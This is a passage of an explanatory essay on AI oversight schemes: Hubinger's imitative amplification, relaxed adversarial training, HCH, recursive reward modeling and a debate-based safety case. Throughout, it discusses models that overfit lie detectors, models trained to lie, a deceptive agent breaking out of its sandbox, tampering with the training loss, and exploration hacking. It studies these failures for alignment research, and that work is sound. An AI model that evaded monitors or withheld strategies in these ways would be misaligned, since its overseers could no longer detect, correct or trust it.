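These experiments only partly test Hubinger's proposal. They used fixed detectors, while Amp(M) is supposed to improve along with M. The detectors checked for lies but not for myopia, and checking for myopia is supposed to reveal the danger before any lying starts. The preference experiments also rewarded undetected lies directly, whereas imitative amplification rewards M for matching Amp(M). The experiments do show that training can overfit a detector even when nobody has given the model a hidden long-term goal. Hubinger thought this part of the problem was solvable.

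### Transparency tools in 2026

An overseer's tools would also need to work on kinds of deception their developers had never seen. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open-source models had generated themselves. On unfamiliar cases, these detectors barely did better than models that were only prompted to spot lies, and larger prompted models often beat them.

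Tests in June 2026 on 31 open-weight models, with up to a trillion parameters, gave similar results. When researchers instructed the models to lie, detectors worked better on the more capable ones. But detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on models that researchers had trained to lie, which are closer to the case that worries Hubinger. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 82 per cent, partly because the researchers had favoured test cases in which the reasoning revealed what the model believed. A deceptive model might not write down its plans, so Amp(M) would need tools that can find them in the model's internal computation.

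## Outer alignment, competitiveness and the four other schemes

Suppose the overseer's tools were good enough for relaxed adversarial training to work, so that M never became deceptive and sincerely tried to match Amp(M). We still wouldn't know whether matching Amp(M) is a safe goal, whether developers could afford the training, or whether the finished model would be capable enough. For imitative amplification, safety and capability both depend on HCH, the endless tree of people that M approaches.

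### HCH as a target

HCH consists only of people, so Hubinger hopes developers can ensure that human reasoning is the only source of intelligent planning in the tree. He wants to prevent memetic selection, for example, in which an idea spreads through the tree because people tend to pass it on, whether or not it is true. People in the tree might also carry out a harmful policy, deliberately or by accident. For example, if each person sees only a tiny part of a question and handles it by simple rules, the whole tree could run an algorithm that nobody in it understands. Hubinger considers these concerns valid but thinks developers can take measures against them. He concludes that outer alignment depends on which people the developers choose and how those people behave.

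Adding relaxed adversarial training should not change the limit if some model can both imitate HCH perfectly and convince the amplified overseer that it is not catastrophic. Such a model has zero imitation loss and zero penalty, so no model can have a lower joint loss. Any other model with a joint loss of zero must also have zero imitation loss, so it answers exactly as HCH would.

If no such model exists, training may prefer one that departs from HCH. Suppose every perfect imitator leaves the overseer with a risk estimate of at least 0.001. With a penalty weight of 50, each has a total loss of at least 0.05, so training would prefer a model with an imitation loss of 0.02 and no penalty. This departure is welcome if HCH itself gives catastrophic answers to some questions. But it could also happen because every perfect imitator is too complicated for the overseer to read, and training would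 then move M away from a safe target to make it easier to inspect.

The argument also assumes infinite training data. With a finite sample, many models fit the sampled questions equally well but answer other questions differently, and the oversight method affects which of these models training finds. Hubinger therefore expects that relaxed adversarial training and intermittent oversight could produce quite different models in practice, even though they have the same limit.

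M's size is finite too. If Amp(M) becomes more capable than any model of that size can be, M can only approximate its answers, and the safety of the approximation depends heavily on how the loss measures distance. For example, Amp(M) might answer a question about a new rail line with a ten-step plan that includes a safety inspection. A model that copied every step except the inspection would match nine of the ten steps, but its plan would be dangerous. A model that closely approximates HCH may therefore be unsafe even if HCH is safe.

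### The cost of training and the limits of splitting questions

Imitative amplification is training competitive only if imitation is an efficient way to learn. Hubinger thought imitating human language, including the images and videos embedded in it, would probably be competitive for general decision-making and other intellectual work, but not for fine motor control. One commenter doubted that any method relying on human feedback could be competitive, citing AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, without waiting for a person to assess each move.

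It also has to be practical to train a model that passes the oversight check. Relaxed adversarial training may need much more of the overseer's time than intermittent oversight, but it trains M to pass the check, while intermittent oversight relies on imitation alone to produce a sufficiently transparent model. Hubinger expects that which approach is more practical will depend on whether this training makes models more transparent overall or leads them to overfit the oversight signal.

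In the lie-detector experiments, training produced honest models when the detector was accurate and evasive ones when it was poor, which suggests that the answer depends on the quality of the overseer. A developer who looked only at how quickly models passed the check could think training had become more efficient when the models had learned to evade the overseer. More frequent passes make the method more competitive only if the overseer is good enough for a pass to be meaningful.

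Performance competitiveness depends on what HCH could do. If a person can always split a task that is too hard into easier parts, a large enough tree of people should be able to complete it. If some important tasks need insight that no such tree can reproduce, imitative amplification will fail at them. Only the people who supply the training data need to be able to split tasks this way, and developers can select and train those people.

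A tree of people might make up for missing insight by generating many candidate answers and keeping the one its members like best. But a wide search for answers that people like will also find persuasive wrong answers. Imitation avoids this danger only while HCH can solve problems without such a search.

### Four alternatives to pure imitation

The other four schemes keep relaxed adversarial training and change what else M learns from. Hubinger compares them on the same criteria:

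| Scheme | Training signal besides the oversight penalty | Limit of training | Checking for myopia | Possible gain in competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | Match Amp(M)'s answers | HCH | Compatible | Baseline for comparison |
| Approval-based amplification | Win Amp(M)'s approval | A tree of people and approval-seeking models | Compatible | Judging an answer is easier than producing one |
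| Recursive reward modeling | Maximise a reward learned from Amp(M)'s feedback | A tree of people and reward-seeking models | Perhaps only over whole episodes | As above, plus long-term strategies |
| Amplification with an auxiliary reinforcement learning (RL) objective | Match Amp(M) and help it earn reward | HCH, if developers phase out the reward | Harder | A richer signal and practice at long tasks |
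| Amplification alongside RL | Match Amp(M) and help it predict a separate agent | HCH, if HCH can predict the agent and its environment | Compatible, but hard if the agent plans ahead | Few restrictions on training the agent |

In *approval-based amplification*, Amp(M) rates M's answers and M is trained to earn high ratings. Developers can include the oversight check in the same rating. The limit is a tree of people and models, rather than of people alone. Each person consults a model trained to earn high ratings from a person who consults another model, and so on. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee anything about such a tree, because every model in it might be exploiting the approval signal. But the limit can be HCH again if people rate each answer by how close it is to what they would have said before seeing it.

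M receives a separate reward for each answer, so a myopic model can do well and the overseer can still check for myopia. But M now gains directly from fooling the person who rates it. This could make M more likely to deceive, and to obscure its internals if the rating depends on them. However, a more useful M might make Amp(M) a better overseer.

The expected gain rests on the idea that people can judge answers more easily than they can produce them. A commenter objected that a rating carries much less information than a complete demonstration. Hubinger replied that evaluation often provides more information, and compared reinforcement learning with copying behaviour. Approval can also reward ideas that no person would have thought of. This is dangerous when an idea seems excellent but takes years to fail, such as a transit plan based on a convincing but false forecast of passenger numbers.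 Until the plan failed, approval-based amplification would look more capable than it was.

*Recursive reward modeling*, which Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, adds a second model that learns from Amp(M)'s feedback how to score behaviour. M then learns to maximise that score. The oversight penalty applies to both models. Here too the limiting tree contains models as well as people, and nobody knows what perfect reward modeling would produce at even one point in the tree.

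When a commenter asked how this would differ from imitation in the limit, Hubinger said that an imitator copies both a person's values and the way the person pursues them. A reward maximiser copies only the values, so it might pursue them through actions the person would never have taken. This makes the scheme potentially more capable but harder to predict.

Recursive reward modeling can reward a sequence of actions for its eventual result, which helps with long-term tasks. That may rule out checking that M is myopic at every step. The overseer could instead check that M has no goals beyond the current episode (one complete attempt at a task), but Hubinger suspects this property is less natural and harder to verify. If the check failed, models in the tree might have different goals for the final output and compete to control it, which would damage performance as well as safety.

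*Amplification with an auxiliary RL objective* keeps imitation and adds a reward. Amp(M) acts in some environment, such as a game, and M earns reward when its answers help the person do well there. Developers can change the balance between the two signals during training. The limit is HCH if they gradually reduce the reward's weight to zero, or whatever behaviour earns the most reward if they phase out imitation instead. Hubinger expects phasing out the reward to usually be safer, because HCH is easier to understand.

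Developers could also let M maximise reward as long as it stays within a fixed distance of HCH. The safety of this version depends on how they measure that distance and whether small departures from HCH are harmless. The missing safety inspection exposed the same weakness.

The added reward could speed up learning and teach M to handle long tasks, although the developers have to pay to run the environment. They could later remove the reward, but the speed-up would last only if doing well in the environment resembles imitating HCH well. The reward could help or harm inner alignment. M has to learn to present information so that a person can use it, which may make M more transparent, but it also learns to change what the person does, which may encourage manipulation. Even a partial reward for long-term results pushes M away from myopia.

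In *Amplification alongside RL*, developers train an agent, π, by reinforcement learning and a separate model, M, to answer questions. M learns to imitate Amp(M) and to give the person enough information about π and its environment for Amp(M) to predict both. Amp(M) oversees both models, so when it inspects π, it relies on a different model, M. At the end, the developers discard π and deploy only M.

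Although π is discarded after training, a deceptive π could still do harm during training, either by choosing actions that steer M's training or by breaking out of its sandbox and doing damage directly. The oversight of π must therefore be at least good enough for Amp(M) to foresee such behaviour. M's training to predict π should help with this. M's own objective is pure prediction, which suits a check for myopia, but it may be hard for M to model an agent that plans far ahead without starting to plan ahead itself.

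This scheme places few restrictions on how developers train π, so it could be the most training competitive of the five. But developers have to train both π and M, so the scheme could lose this advantage if they struggle to transfer π's abilities to M. The limit is HCH if the developers phase out the other signals, and it should still be HCH if they keep them, as long as HCH can fully predict π and its environment.

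A commenter on Hubinger's post graded all eleven proposals by how powerful the resulting system would be and how much the commenter would trust it in unfamiliar situations. Among these five, recursive reward modeling scored high on power and low on trust, while amplification alongside RL scored medium-low on power and medium on trust. Imitative amplification scored medium on power and medium-low on trust. The commenter called the grades a raw statement of feelings and thought amplification in general was more trouble than it was worth.

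### Objections to the criteria

Rohin Shah's review of the overview questioned using perfect performance as a test of outer alignment. Shah argued that optimal behaviour in the real world can be strange in ways that may not matter. For example, the optimal policy for any loss function is arguably to tamper with the loss so that it is always zero, or even negative infinity. The only reply under Hubinger's post corrected a wording error.

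The objection also applies to imitation. A model that seized control of the computer calculating the imitation loss could get a loss of zero without resembling HCH at all. The favourable verdict on imitative amplification holds only if we treat the loss as a fixed comparison between two answers and assume M cannot tamper with it.

Hubinger judged that microscope AI, a proposal to train a predictive model and then study what it has learned, was probably not outer aligned. He relied on Paul Christiano's argument that perfect prediction can be dangerous, roughly because a perfect predictor would have to consider the possibility that it is in a simulation whose creators want to influence its predictions. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* (2021) points out that this reasoning would leave almost nothing outer aligned, and therefore rejects the definition of outer alignment behind it.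 It treats the danger as an inner alignment problem, and assumes that an optimal model outside a simulation would act as if it were outside one. This would protect the verdict on HCH, but it would also give the overseer one more failure to look for inside M.

Another commenter on Hubinger's post doubted that the two kinds of competitiveness were distinct. They argued that if more training always improves a model, then a model that performs too poorly just needs more training, and only the rate of improvement matters. Someone replied that most training methods eventually stop producing improvements and that further progress then requires new algorithms, as it did with AlphaZero. The first commenter accepted this for a single model but not for a class of similar models, since developers can spend more on training a larger model. Someone else pointed out that poor performance remains a disadvantage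 for as long as the model is used, whereas developers pay for training only once.

The distinction fits imitative amplification well. If people cannot split a problem into manageable parts, further training only brings M closer to a tree that can't solve it, and a larger M has the same limit. Recurring costs have also become more important since 2020. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Much of their improvement comes from this extra computation on each question, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

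### Training practice since 2020

In 2020, Hubinger still considered it an open question whether advanced AI would need reinforcement learning. Developers of leading models now use it on top of imitation. They first train a model to predict text, much of it written by people, and then reward it for answers that human or AI judges prefer and for solving problems that a computer can check. In the first reasoning models, reinforcement learning added only about 1 per cent to the cost of training, but developers have since relied on it more.

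Hubinger was partly right about imitation, which supplied most of the training for very capable language models. But developers have found reinforcement learning worth adding even for mathematics and programming, the kind of intellectual work where he expected imitation to compete. No leading laboratory seems to have publicly reported training a model by imitative amplification. This is weak evidence about whether the method would work, since nobody appears to have tried it at scale.

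Current practice has more in common with approval-based amplification and the auxiliary RL objective. Developers often penalise a model during reinforcement learning for moving too far from its starting version, which resembles Hubinger's idea of maximising reward within a fixed distance of HCH. But the starting version imitates a huge mixture of text rather than a carefully instructed tree of people, so Hubinger's argument that HCH is a safe target gives little reassurance about the models of 2026.

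### Debate and low-stakes settings

Work on using AI to help oversee AI has continued in other forms, including debate. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge decides between them, and training rewards the winner. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to show before trusting a somewhat superhuman system to do AI research inside a company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

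Their ideal standard resembles HCH. It is a complete tree of arguments and counterarguments, with a simulated human judgement at the end of every branch. Nobody could afford to run it, so the debaters follow one branch, and good debaters should choose the branch that reveals who would have won overall. The safety case then rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible strategies.
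2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The last claim limits the argument to *low-stakes* settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the delay before retraining, *T* the total number of decisions and ε′ the error rate left after training. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss, compared with an aligned system, would then be at most on the order of

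ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*.

Both terms are multiplied by ρ. If one decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ would be enormous and the bound would offer no protection, however quickly the developers retrained the system.

To keep ρ small, the researchers imagine an agent that works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and then has its data centre reset. A checking model debates the paper several times, and the developers use it only if it passes every time. The researchers assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. If the agent takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it makes one error per run on average, so sabotage is very unlikely if it requires 20 bad actions but not if it requires only one.

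Relaxed adversarial training is meant for the high-stakes case, in which a single failure may be irreversible. The fourth claim fails by definition in this case, and the third fails because a system that had only pretended to be aligned could act before retraining corrected it. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend their methods to such settings, perhaps by having the system propose many candidate actions and checking them before it acts. They acknowledge that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't operate in low-stakes settings.

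They do not think the argument is strong with current techniques, even when the stakes are low. As with HCH, some good judgements, such as a researcher's sense of which project is promising, may be hard to defend step by step. Another problem is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The researchers strongly expect that ruling this out will require new methods for examining a model's internals, so debate has not removed the need for the transparency tools that Hubinger's proposal depends on.
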